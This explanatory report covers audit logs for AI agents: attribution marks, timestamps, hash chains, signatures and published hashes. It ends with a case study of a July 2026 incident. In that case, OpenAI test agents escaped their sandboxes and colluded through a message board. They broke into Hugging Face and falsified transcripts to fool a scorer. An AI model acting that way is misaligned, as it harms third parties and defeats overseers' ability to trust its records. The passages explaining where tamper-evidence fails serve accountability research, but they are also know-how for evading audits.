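If only the text survives, a reviewer may still be able to use a hidden statistical signal in it to tell which agent wrote it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls this method implicit execution tracing.

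Each agent has its own key. A model writes by scoring every possible next token and then picking one according to the scores. The method shifts these scores slightly, in a pattern that depends on the agent's key and the preceding text. A single token is almost no evidence of which agent wrote it, but over a longer passage the agent's choices tend to follow its own pattern. An auditor who has all the keys slides a window of 64 tokens along the text and calculates how well the tokens in it fit each agent's pattern. A change in the best match suggests that a different agent wrote the next passage.

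The method scored far lower for agents than for tokens, but the two results measure different things:

| | Token accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which agent wrote this token? | Which agent was responsible for the failure? |
| What the percentage counts | Tokens | Failed tasks |
| Test material | Conversations among four to six agents | Transcripts from a separate collection of failed tasks |
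| Result | 81.8 to 86.7% | 21.5 to 24.5% without agent names |

Agent accuracy is lower than token accuracy because it requires an extra judgment. After the method has reconstructed who wrote what, a language model has to decide which agent was responsible for the failure. Removing names does not explain the gap between the two results, since the token test also worked from the text alone. Even with all the names in place, the model chose the correct agent in only 33 to 54 per cent of cases. Removing them lowered this to 21.5 to 24.5 per cent.

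Comparing this with the 0 to 4.2 per cent achieved without the hidden marks overstates the method's benefit, because a transcript with no names gives the language model no name to choose. In the token test, which offers a fairer comparison, a statistical method that used only the content of the text got 73 to 77 per cent of tokens right, so the marks added 5 to 12 percentage points.

The method requires every agent to cooperate and the auditor to hold the keys, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test it against anyone trying to remove or forge the marks. Ordinary rewriting also weakens the marks. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced token accuracy by more than 5 points. *TRACE* (2026) raises the more basic objection that agent logs keep tool calls and their arguments but lose most of the tokens that would carry a mark. Some researchers therefore mark the agent's choice of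 actions instead, but an agent often has only one suitable tool at a given step, and pushing it towards another would spoil the task.

Even intact marks would not identify Dana or Lee, since neither of them wrote the email.

### Four times for one event

An event also has more than one time. For the email, they could be:

| Time | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event time | The mail service sends the email | 09:07:21 |
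| Recording time | The mail service writes its log entry | 09:07:23 |
| Searchable from | The company's central log search includes the entry | 09:25 |
| Reading time | An analyst opens the entry | 10:40, six days later |

A reviewer needs the event time to reconstruct what happened. If an entry has only a recording time, the sequence can be misleading. For example, a program that collects entries for a minute and stamps them all when it writes them to disk will make a minute of steady activity look like a sudden burst. An action that takes a while, such as a long database query, needs both a start and an end time.

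The recording time helps a reviewer judge how far to trust an entry, since one written days after the event may be a reconstruction. The time the entry became searchable is the earliest that an analyst or an automatic alarm could have found it through the central search. An analyst who searched there at 09:15 and found nothing did not overlook the email. The reading time shows when the company could have started to respond, but it is available only if the search tool logs its users' activity.

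Surapani and colleagues add that all the logs along a chain must stay available and searchable for as long as an investigation might need them. Once the company deletes any one of these logs, investigators can no longer reconstruct the full chain.

Time zones can introduce errors of many hours. The Medicare intrusion took place on 18 June US time, which was 19 June in Australia, so an investigator who searched for the wrong date could have missed it. Storing every timestamp in one agreed time zone avoids this.

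### When clocks disagree

Suppose the mail server's clock is three seconds slow and the gateway's is right. Each log entry has an identifier (here, a letter) and a parent link, which is the identifier of the entry that led to it.

| Entry | Event | Actual time | Logged time | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The gateway holds the email | 09:03:05 | 09:03:05 | The agent's tool call |
| B | Lee approves it | 09:07:20 | 09:07:20 | A |
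| C | The mail service sends it | 09:07:21 | 09:07:18 | B |
| D | The gateway receives confirmation | 09:07:22 | 09:07:22 | C |

If the company merges the two logs and sorts them by time, the order becomes A, C, B, D. The email seems to have left two seconds before Lee approved it, and a reviewer would conclude that the agent had broken the rule on outside email. Clock error can also hide a real violation. If the mail server's clock were three seconds fast and the email had left two seconds before the approval, the log would show it leaving one second after the approval.

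If two clocks may differ by up to three seconds, their timestamps show which of two events came first only when the timestamps are more than three seconds apart. This matters more for agents than for people because an agent can make several tool calls within three seconds.

The parent links restore the order without relying on any clock. When Lee approves the email, the gateway creates an unpredictable identifier for entry B and passes it to the mail service with the request to send. The mail service copies the identifier into entry C. The mail service could not have had the identifier before the gateway created it, so it must have sent the email after Lee approved it.

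The links also let the reviewer estimate the clock error. The email left between B and D, or between 09:07:20 and 09:07:22 on the gateway's clock. The mail server logged the sending at 09:07:18, so its clock was two to four seconds behind the gateway's. The reviewer can then correct the mail server's other entries from that morning, as long as its clock ran steadily.

Parent links work only if every system passes them on, and they order only events that are connected. Suppose the agent had started two sub-agents at once, one to read the customer records and one to draft the email. If neither passed anything to the other, no link would show whether the read or the draft came first. A link also doesn't prove that one event was the reason for the next. Anyone who controls both machines could write false links and times, which is why some systems get trusted timestamps from an outside service.

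### When somebody saw it

A log rarely records when a person saw something. It usually records an earlier event that made the text visible, and sometimes a later event that could not have happened unless the person had seen it. When both are logged, the person first saw the text at some point between them.

Suppose the agent mentioned the colleague's salary in a message that appeared on Dana's screen at 09:08, and Dana asked the agent about that figure at 09:20. She must have seen it between those times. If she told a coworker at 09:15 that she knew nothing about anyone's pay, the log can't show whether she was lying. If different machines recorded the two events and their clocks may be three seconds off, the company should widen the interval by three seconds at each end.

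The customer could have read the email at any time from 09:07:21. A reply at 14:30 that quoted the price would show that they had read at least that part by then. Without a reply or another later event, the interval has no end, and they might have read the email immediately, a week later or not at all.

A harness that saves every request also saves the exact times the model received the payroll snippet, but Dana first saw the salary at an unknown point within her interval.

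The same reasoning applies to organisations. OpenAI must have discovered the Medicare intrusion between the July break-in at Hugging Face and 12 August, so treating 12 August as the date of discovery could be wrong by several weeks.

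## Tamper evidence and the independence of the record

Even if the gateway records every name and time correctly, someone can change the log before a reviewer reads it. Suppose that, a week after the customer letter, an administrator at Dana's company changes "payroll sheet" to "price list" in the entry for 09:01. In a plain text file or an ordinary database table, the edited entry looks like any other. A tamper-evident log lets a reviewer detect such edits but doesn't prevent them.

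### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a small change to the text gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash.

In a hash chain, the hash of each log entry also depends on the hash before it:

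h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function, and h(i) is the hash the gateway stores with the entry. Since h(i−1) depends on h(i−2), and so on, each hash depends on every entry up to that point.

The table shows the gateway's last four entries from Dana's session. The chain starts from 5c20, the hash of the 09:00 search entry. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

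| i | Entry | Stored hash | Hash that a reviewer computes after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:01, denied: open the payroll sheet (edited to "price list") | 9e14 | 27b8 |
| 2 | 09:02, allowed: read 40 customer records | c3f7 | 60ad |
| 3 | 09:03, held: email to the customer | 18d2 | f491 |
| 4 | 09:07, approved by Lee: email to the customer | a56b | 0e3c |

The reviewer starts from 5c20 and recomputes each hash in turn. The edited entry gives 27b8 instead of the recorded 9e14. Each later hash depends on the one before it, so the other three don't match either. To hide the edit, the administrator would have to replace all four hashes, not just the first. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent, uses this kind of chain and reports the first link that fails, so the reviewer knows where to start looking.

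### What the chain does not detect

If the administrator deletes the newest entry, Lee's approval at 09:07, the other three still match, because none of them depends on the fourth. The log then seems to show an email that the gateway held and nobody approved. A reviewer could detect the deletion only if they knew from another source that the last hash should be a56b or that the log should have a fourth entry.

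Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, write that an auditor can recompute the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Recomputing the chain reveals that entries were cut from the end only if the auditor knows where the log should end. Their checking program reports how many entries it has read, so an auditor with a separate count could notice the loss.

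The chain also fails if the person who controls the log rewrites all of it. Hash functions are public, so the administrator can compute 27b8, 60ad, f491 and 0e3c as easily as the reviewer can. Once these replace the stored hashes, the edited log passes the check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that took about 48 microseconds to record and chain an entry. At that speed, rewriting a million entries would take less than a minute.

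Finally, a chain contains only what was logged. If the agent's script reads the payroll sheet without going through the gateway, there is no entry to alter or delete, so every link still matches and the check doesn't reveal the read.

### Signatures and erased keys

A digital signature makes rewriting the log harder. The gateway signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An administrator who can edit the log but lacks the private key can't produce a valid signature for the edited entry.

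Nian and colleagues rank the protection of logs on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Signed logs rank highest because outsiders can check them without relying on the system that produced them. The Aegis gateway's records reach this level, but the scale doesn't cover who holds the signing key. If the key is on the gateway's machine, an intruder who takes over that machine can sign a rewritten log.

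Changing and erasing keys protects the older entries from such an intruder. Bellare and Yee, who formalised the idea in 1997, called the property forward integrity. At Dana's company it could work like this:

1. When the log starts, the gateway and a separate computer share a secret key.
2. The gateway uses this key to compute a check value for every entry in the first minute.
3. At the end of the minute, the gateway derives a new key from the old one with a function that nobody can practically run backwards. It then erases the old key.
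4. It repeats this every minute. The separate computer still has the first key, so it can derive all the later ones and check any entry.

An intruder who breaks in at 09:05 finds only the key for that minute. They can't work out the key for 09:01, so they can't give the edited payroll entry a valid check value. But from 09:05 onwards they can write whatever they like. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit in their own system, which protects entries written before a takeover but can't guarantee that later ones are true.

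Erasing keys does little to stop the company itself, which could keep a copy of the first key and use it to forge the whole log. An old key may also survive by accident, for example in a backup of the gateway's memory.

### Hash trees

Suppose the customer has the latest hash of the company's log and wants proof that Lee's approval is in it. With a hash chain, the customer would have to recompute every hash from the approval to the end of the log, which could mean hundreds of thousands of entries. The company may also not want to show the customer the log.

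A hash tree shortens the proof. Call the hashes of the four entries a, b, c and d. The company combines them in pairs and then combines the results:

- ab = H(a, b) and cd = H(c, d)
- root = H(ab, cd)

To prove that the approval, entry four, is in the log, the company gives the customer that entry and the hashes c and ab. The customer computes d from the entry, cd from c and d, and then the root from ab and cd. If the result equals the root they already hold, the entry was in the log when the company computed that root. The only information the customer receives about the other three entries is those two hashes.

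Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries takes about 20 doublings, so a proof for one entry needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach designed a tamper-evident log on this principle in 2009. The keeper of their log can also prove that today's version contains yesterday's entries unchanged.

The proof works only for entries that exist, so the company cannot use a set of 20 hashes to confirm that its agent never requested the payroll sheet.

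### Publishing the latest hash

The last hash of a chain, or the root of a tree, depends on the contents of the whole log up to that point. If Dana's company sends a56b to an outside auditor at 09:10, the administrator can no longer delete the approval or rewrite the chain without creating a mismatch with the auditor's copy of the hash. The hash doesn't reveal the entries to the auditor. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes the result as a proof of existence and integrity, which shows that the record existed by a certain time and hasn't changed since, but not that its entries were true.

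A dishonest company could still keep two logs, each with its own matching hash, and show its auditor the one in which Lee approved the email and the customer the other. *NovaFabric* (2026) adopts a defence in which several independent witnesses sign each published hash before anyone accepts it. The company would then have to persuade the witnesses to sign two conflicting versions.

Publication doesn't protect entries made since the last published hash. If the company published a hash every evening, the administrator could edit the morning's entries until then.

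### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine a chain, a tree and outside publication in one recorder for agents. Each entry has eight parts, including the action that the model proposed, the rule applied to it, any human approval, what actually ran, and which other agent had delegated the task. After every 100 entries, the recorder builds a tree and combines its root M(t) with the value for the previous batch:

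R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))

It then publishes R(t) on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. The entries stay private. If the company removed a whole batch, the next published value would point back to a value the company could no longer account for.

To test the recorder, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial entries at ten positions, including the last two.

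| Attack | Plain log | With chain | With chain and tree | With publication as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second, consistent history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain failed to detect tampering at one of the ten positions, the last entry. Each entry stores the hash of the one before it, so no hash covers the last one. The tree did cover it, because the log's 10,000 entries filled exactly 100 batches. If the log had stopped partway through a batch, the last entry would still have been unprotected.

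The first three attacks left the later hashes unchanged. In the fourth, an administrator recomputes them to produce a second consistent history, and only publication detected this. The fourth row is therefore the most important for real disputes.

The reported overhead of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry includes the time and space used by a plain log, about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. The protection itself added roughly 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. An entry that completed a batch took around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder also had to sign the transaction for the blockchain.

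The cost of publication depends on the network and the batch size. For 100,000 entries in batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate 2.30 US dollars on a cheaper network built on the Ethereum blockchain, and 6,885 dollars on Ethereum itself. At one entry per second, new entries would stay unpublished for up to 100 seconds. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds and cost about 23 dollars on the cheaper network. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network but assumed the prices.

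They don't recommend a blockchain for every company. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain enough if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. If both sides of a possible dispute already trust the same auditor or timestamping service, using it may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. The case for a blockchain is stronger when two organisations haven't agreed on anything in advance, as with Dana's company and its customer. The tests didn't include any of the alternatives.

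An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, and the recorder isn't meant to guarantee completeness. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which version of the software is active, which would make a bypass harder but not impossible. The blockchain holds only hashes, so a company that loses the entries can prove that a log existed but not what it contained. When the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps running and the unprotected period grows. A company could also deliberately delay publication while it edits the latest batch, unless an outsider checks that the hashes arrive on schedule.

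### Model histories and a draft format

Ojewale and colleagues apply a hash chain to a model's history. Their open-source library records training runs, tests, approvals and configuration changes. At Dana's company, it could establish which version of the model was in use at 09:00 and who had approved it. It doesn't record an agent's tool calls, so the payroll request would not appear. Ojewale and colleagues say the library adds little overhead but report no measurements.

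*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for recording the actions themselves. It is an Internet-Draft that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The draft is not a standard, and this version expired on 29 September 2026. Each record in the format contains the SHA-256 hash of the previous record. Signing a record with the agent's private key is optional and takes one or two milliseconds.

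To protect privacy, the format records a hash of the tool's arguments, and the company has to keep the arguments themselves in a separate system. The 09:01 record in Dana's log would therefore not name the payroll sheet. If the company had lost the arguments, a reviewer could only guess them and check whether the hash of each guess matched.

Each session also starts a new chain, so someone could delete all of Dana's session without breaking a link in any other. The company could detect the deletion if it had stored the session's closing hash elsewhere, as Sharif recommends. If someone deleted only the end of the session, the log would look as if the session had crashed, and the monitoring software should then add its own closing record.

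The rule for erasing personal data creates another way to remove evidence. The company replaces the deleted record with a marker that gives the reason and keeps the original record's hash. The next link doesn't match the marker, but the checking software accepts the mismatch because of the saved hash. An administrator could replace the payroll denial with such a marker and cite a privacy request. The reviewer would know that a record had been there, but would have only the company's word for why it was deleted.

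### False entries with valid hashes

The methods above protect entries after a program has written them, but they don't prevent or detect entries that were false when written.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, had Aider, a coding harness, keep a hash chain over its own log, and then made it falsify the log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had computed correct hashes for an incorrect log. A separate log that the researchers kept outside the harness exposed the falsification in all 28.

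A harness can also produce a misleading log by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects any reply with more than one tool call and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection message. In tests with one model, 19 of 28 runs lost tool calls through this or a similar rejection. A reviewer who counted blocked attempts in these logs would miss these calls, and a hash chain would not reveal the gaps.

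Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. A language model read the frameworks' source code, and a second model agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts. The human spot check did not cover this question, so the result deserves some caution.

### Degrees of independence

A record is more independent when fewer of the people and programs it describes can change it.

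| Who keeps the record | Example | Who could still falsify it | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same process | The harness writes its own log | The harness, anyone who can change its code, and an agent that can edit its files | The company |
| The same machine | The operating system logs file openings | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine, including an agent that obtains them | The company |
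| A separate administrator | The security team runs a log server that the agent's team can't change | The security team, or a manager with power over both teams | The company |
| A separate organisation | The model provider keeps its own copy of each request | The provider, or a harness that sends it false information | The provider |
| The counterparty | The customer's mail server logs the email's arrival | The customer's organisation | The customer's organisation |

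The security team's server protects the log against a faulty agent or a dishonest developer. It protects the log less well against the company, because both teams answer to the same management. If the customer sued over the email, the company might prefer that the log did not exist.

Dai and colleagues' own outside log had this limit, because they both ran the experiment and kept it. They therefore retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy was identical to theirs. This kind of check requires the provider to keep the data, so a company that had chosen zero data retention could not use it.

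A more independent record isn't always more informative. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed the output of a failing software test to a pass before it reached the harness's log or the model. The provider's copy would have contained the same false result, because the provider receives only what the harness sends. But a record of the programs running on the agent's machine included the failing test's exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends. This record exposed the false result in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

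A counterparty knows first-hand what reached it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for every call it receives, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it could alter a receipt. But the owner would get receipts only from services that take part, and a service could sign a false one. A counterparty may also have an interest in the outcome. For example, a customer who wants compensation has a reason to say that the email contained a colleague's salary.

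### "The chain verifies, so the log is true and complete"

A successful check of a hash chain shows only that the entries have not changed since the program wrote them. Even this requires that someone outside the company's control has held the latest hash, since otherwise the company could have rewritten the whole chain. The Aider test shows that unchanged entries can still be false.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that no check of the log alone can establish that it is complete. Their proof compares two possible histories. In the first, Dana's agent sends two emails to outside addresses, both with a manager's approval. In the second, it also sends a third without approval, which the harness leaves out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, including its hashes, signatures and published values, so any method that reads only the log must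 give the same verdict for both. Whether that verdict is that every email had approval or that some email lacked it, it will be wrong for one of the histories, so the only safe verdict is that the question can't be decided from the log.

If a fail-closed gateway handles all outgoing mail, a company may be right that no email can leave without an entry, which would make the second history impossible. The evidence for that claim would be the network's design and tests of the gateway, not the hash chain.

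A reviewer can compare the agent's log with a counterparty's. An email in the customer's log but not the agent's points to an omission, and an email in the agent's log but not the customer's points to a false entry or a failed delivery. Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison with their own outside log. They altered one item in each of 66 records and fixed the comparison rules in advance. The comparison detected 64 of the alterations, and the check for added or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The records came from short coding tasks, and the outside log covered everything that passed between the harness and the model. A company that has only scattered logs from customers and suppliers should expect a lower detection rate.

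Comparing records can also reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which a firm's signed and chained agent log lists three emails with attachments sent outside the firm. The log passes verification, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route the log doesn't cover, its entry may have been lost, or a person may have used the same account. The firm can't tell which until another record identifies the program that sent the email.

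Some actions have no counterparty. The payroll snippet that entered the model's context at 09:00 came from the company's own search index, so no outside service handled the search. In other cases the reviewer doesn't know whom to ask. If the agent had uploaded the snippet to an unfamiliar website, the reviewer would not learn of it from the customer's mail log, even if that log matched the audit log perfectly.

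Agreement between two logs is also weak evidence if both got the information from the same source. Suppose the agent's software sends the database Dana's name as the user it is acting for, and the database copies the name into its log. Both logs then name Dana, but the software supplied the name for both.

Showing that a rule was broken once is easier than showing that it was never broken. One email that the agent certainly sent, and that is missing from a complete list of approvals, refutes the claim that a manager approves every outside email. To support the claim, the company needs an independent record that would have shown any violation. The disagreement over whether OpenAI's agent read credentials on the Medicare portal raises the same problem. A hash chain over OpenAI's records could show that nobody had changed them since June, but not that they include every file the agent read.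 The portal's own log might settle the question, if Services Australia kept one and it covers file reads.

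## The records of the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI learned by comparing records with Hugging Face that its own agents had broken into the platform. Weeks earlier, some OpenAI staff had noticed the behaviour that led to the break-in. The agents had also falsified part of the evidence.

### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through a particular flaw. An agent passes by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them from reaching the internet or each other. However, they all downloaded software packages from the same internal server, and they discovered they could leave messages for each other there.

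Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report.

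Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

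On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 of its worker machines and copied four private code repositories.

### Who held which records

| Record | Who held it | Who read it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, including recorded reasoning | OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers after the break-in; METR and Redwood from 29 July |
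| Messages on the board | OpenAI, on the package server | The agents as they worked; OpenAI's responders, who recognised an earlier board on 27 June; METR and Redwood from 29 July |
| Network and package-server logs, and the alerts based on them | OpenAI | OpenAI's responders on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
| Files that the agents had stored on an outside platform | A company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | OpenAI's responders by 20 July |
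| Hugging Face's records of the intrusion | Hugging Face | Its own investigators, who had evidence of stolen credentials before OpenAI made contact on 20 July |

The agents wrote the board's messages for each other, so it was not an audit log. It was still valuable to investigators, because they could compare it with the transcripts and see what was missing from either one.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before 20 July

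| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent use a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports a port sweep, a search for reachable services, inside the research network |
| 5 July | After the package server fails under heavy use, responders find that someone has gained administrator rights, and take it offline |
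| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt server |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads responders to stop ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in |
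| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

On 27 June, responders used the logs to trace the port sweep to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. The staff may have considered the alert normal, since a hacking test can be expected to set off security alerts.

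The finding also did not reach the people who needed it. When OpenAI dealt with the server failure on 5 and 6 July, the message board was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", so whether "OpenAI knew" about it then depends on which people at the company are meant. The company repaired the flaw that the agents had used and restarted the tests, and within about a day agents were communicating through the new server.

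Failed requests could have given another warning. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server returned error code 400, which means "bad request". The first successful connection came about 35 hours later. OpenAI's list of events doesn't identify who made the three attempts, and the cybersecurity tests were still paused at the time. The error code alone doesn't show whether a security rule blocked the requests or the server couldn't process them.

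The evidence from 9 July is clearer. An agent tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls denied the request, and the agent then got out through the package server. As with Dana's payroll request, someone who saw only the denial would have had reason to think the controls had worked. OpenAI's report mentions no alert about the denial.

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the June alert came two weeks before the break-in and didn't prevent it. A change to the response rules may matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. Under such a rule, the responders on 27 June would probably have had to pause the run, because they had confirmed that the alert was real.

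### How the two companies' records matched

Hugging Face had found and contained the intrusion without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 13 July, it locked them out and asked Modal, a cloud company, to shut off a customer's sandbox. The agents had broken into this sandbox and were using it as a relay, so Hugging Face first traced the intrusion to a Modal customer that wasn't involved.

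Wijk and colleagues report that on 10 July, Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests as automated traffic because they came directly from an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face logged those refusals, it had a record of OpenAI's address the day before the break-in. But large public websites often refuse automated traffic, and nobody yet had a reason to pick these refusals out.

The two companies were in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a possible victim. The connection came three days later, by a different route:

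1. OpenAI's responders were investigating an attack on the company's own systems. They found an account on Organization 1's platform where agents had stored files.
2. Among the files were credentials for Hugging Face, so they contacted the company.
3. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of its own incident.
4. It added that its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

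The credentials alone left some doubt, because more than one thief could have stolen them, but the server name and the storage account made a coincidence very unlikely. Neither company's records had been enough to identify the agents, although both had held important evidence for days. The alert that led to the discovery came from the attack on OpenAI's systems. If the agents had stopped after Hugging Face, OpenAI might have found out much later.

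Hugging Face's records could show what the intruders did on its servers, but not why. OpenAI's transcripts contained the agents' instructions and reasoning. Hugging Face says it ended the intrusion on 13 July by cutting off access. This matches OpenAI's transcripts from that day, in which agents found that their stolen credentials no longer worked.

### Six days at OpenAI

Three investigators from METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke with nine researchers at some length. OpenAI gave them transcripts and a copy of the message board, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

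OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

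For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by searching for the board's name. Some were also in the first set, and the two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact tool call and six more to a likely agent. They conclude that the agents in the set produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. With one message in the sample untraced, the result supports a figure of about 95% or higher, but not necessarily one well above it.

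This test measures coverage against a second record, which is rare in practice. But it covers only activity on the board, so it wouldn't reveal whether an agent that took part in the attack without using the board was missing from both records.

The transcripts also had gaps. Sometimes an agent's container, the closed-off environment it ran in, returned to an earlier state. This reset erased the latest part of the transcript and the agent's context, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent found messages under its own name that it had no record of sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3 to 4 per cent of what agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts ended too early. One agent's last known message appeared about three and a half hours after its transcript stopped. With these losses, the set contained a little over 90 per cent of the board's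 activity.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Neither report explains why, though the investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs.

### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover the timestamps with the time and computing power available.

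Wijk and colleagues estimated the times of the agents' actions from moments when an agent learned the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. If an agent saw 10:00 and later 10:10, with nine steps in between, they spaced the steps one minute apart. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so errors are probably larger in long stretches without one. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

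The recorded times are accurate enough to follow the attack, but not always to tell who did something first. For example, one agent's announcement made falsified tool results popular on the board. Three other agents seem to have produced such results slightly earlier, but the investigators can't rule out an error in the times.

The two reports also give different start times for the board. OpenAI puts the first message at 16:01 on 8 July, and Wijk and colleagues put it at about 23:00. They may have counted different events, since Wijk and colleagues say the board's founder created test entries about seven hours before sending a message meant for other agents.

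### Who wrote and read the messages

The name on a message did not prove who had written it, because any agent could use any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action. Agents then began to sign messages, and by the end of the day 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had published the key, but not which agent that was. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators identified writers more reliably by finding the tool call that had posted each message.

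It was harder to establish which messages an agent had read than which it had written. Each message was the name of a folder, so an agent that listed the folders could receive thousands of messages at once. By the evening of 9 July, the full list was about 14 megabytes long. Wijk and colleagues counted a message as read only when the agent reacted to it substantially. Their data therefore show which messages agents used, but not every message that entered the agents' contexts.

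The investigators couldn't read all of this themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts and summarise what it found. They checked as much as they could by hand. The summaries contained errors, and one understated the seriousness of an agent's attempt to pass off malicious code as a harmless test. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them.

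The two reports differ even on how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found. Wijk and colleagues write that it found two on the morning of 10 July. OpenAI gives the number as 14, and neither explains the difference.

### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain tool calls that the agents had falsified. These transcripts show a different command from the one that ran, or output that the command did not produce. The agents did this to appear to have obtained their flags legitimately. In the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents said they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

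An early search for deception missed the tampering. The investigators found the first examples on their third visit, while following up that search, and then ran a new search specifically for tampering. The new search still missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board, so the count of 96 is a minimum.

The known cases of falsification were small tests and easy to recognise once someone looked. In one transcript, a command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The agent then noted in its reasoning that the test had worked. Agents worked hard to falsify actions and results, but the investigators found no sign that they had altered their recorded reasoning. Without that reasoning, the log would have been much harder to interpret. More careful falsification might leave no visible contradiction, and the investigators can't rule out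 that some transcripts contain it.

As with Dai and colleagues' altered software test, a hash chain would not have exposed the false results.

Agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries. They found logs inside their own containers and edited them, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, so these edits didn't affect them. The investigators found no successful change to an earlier transcript entry up to 13 July.

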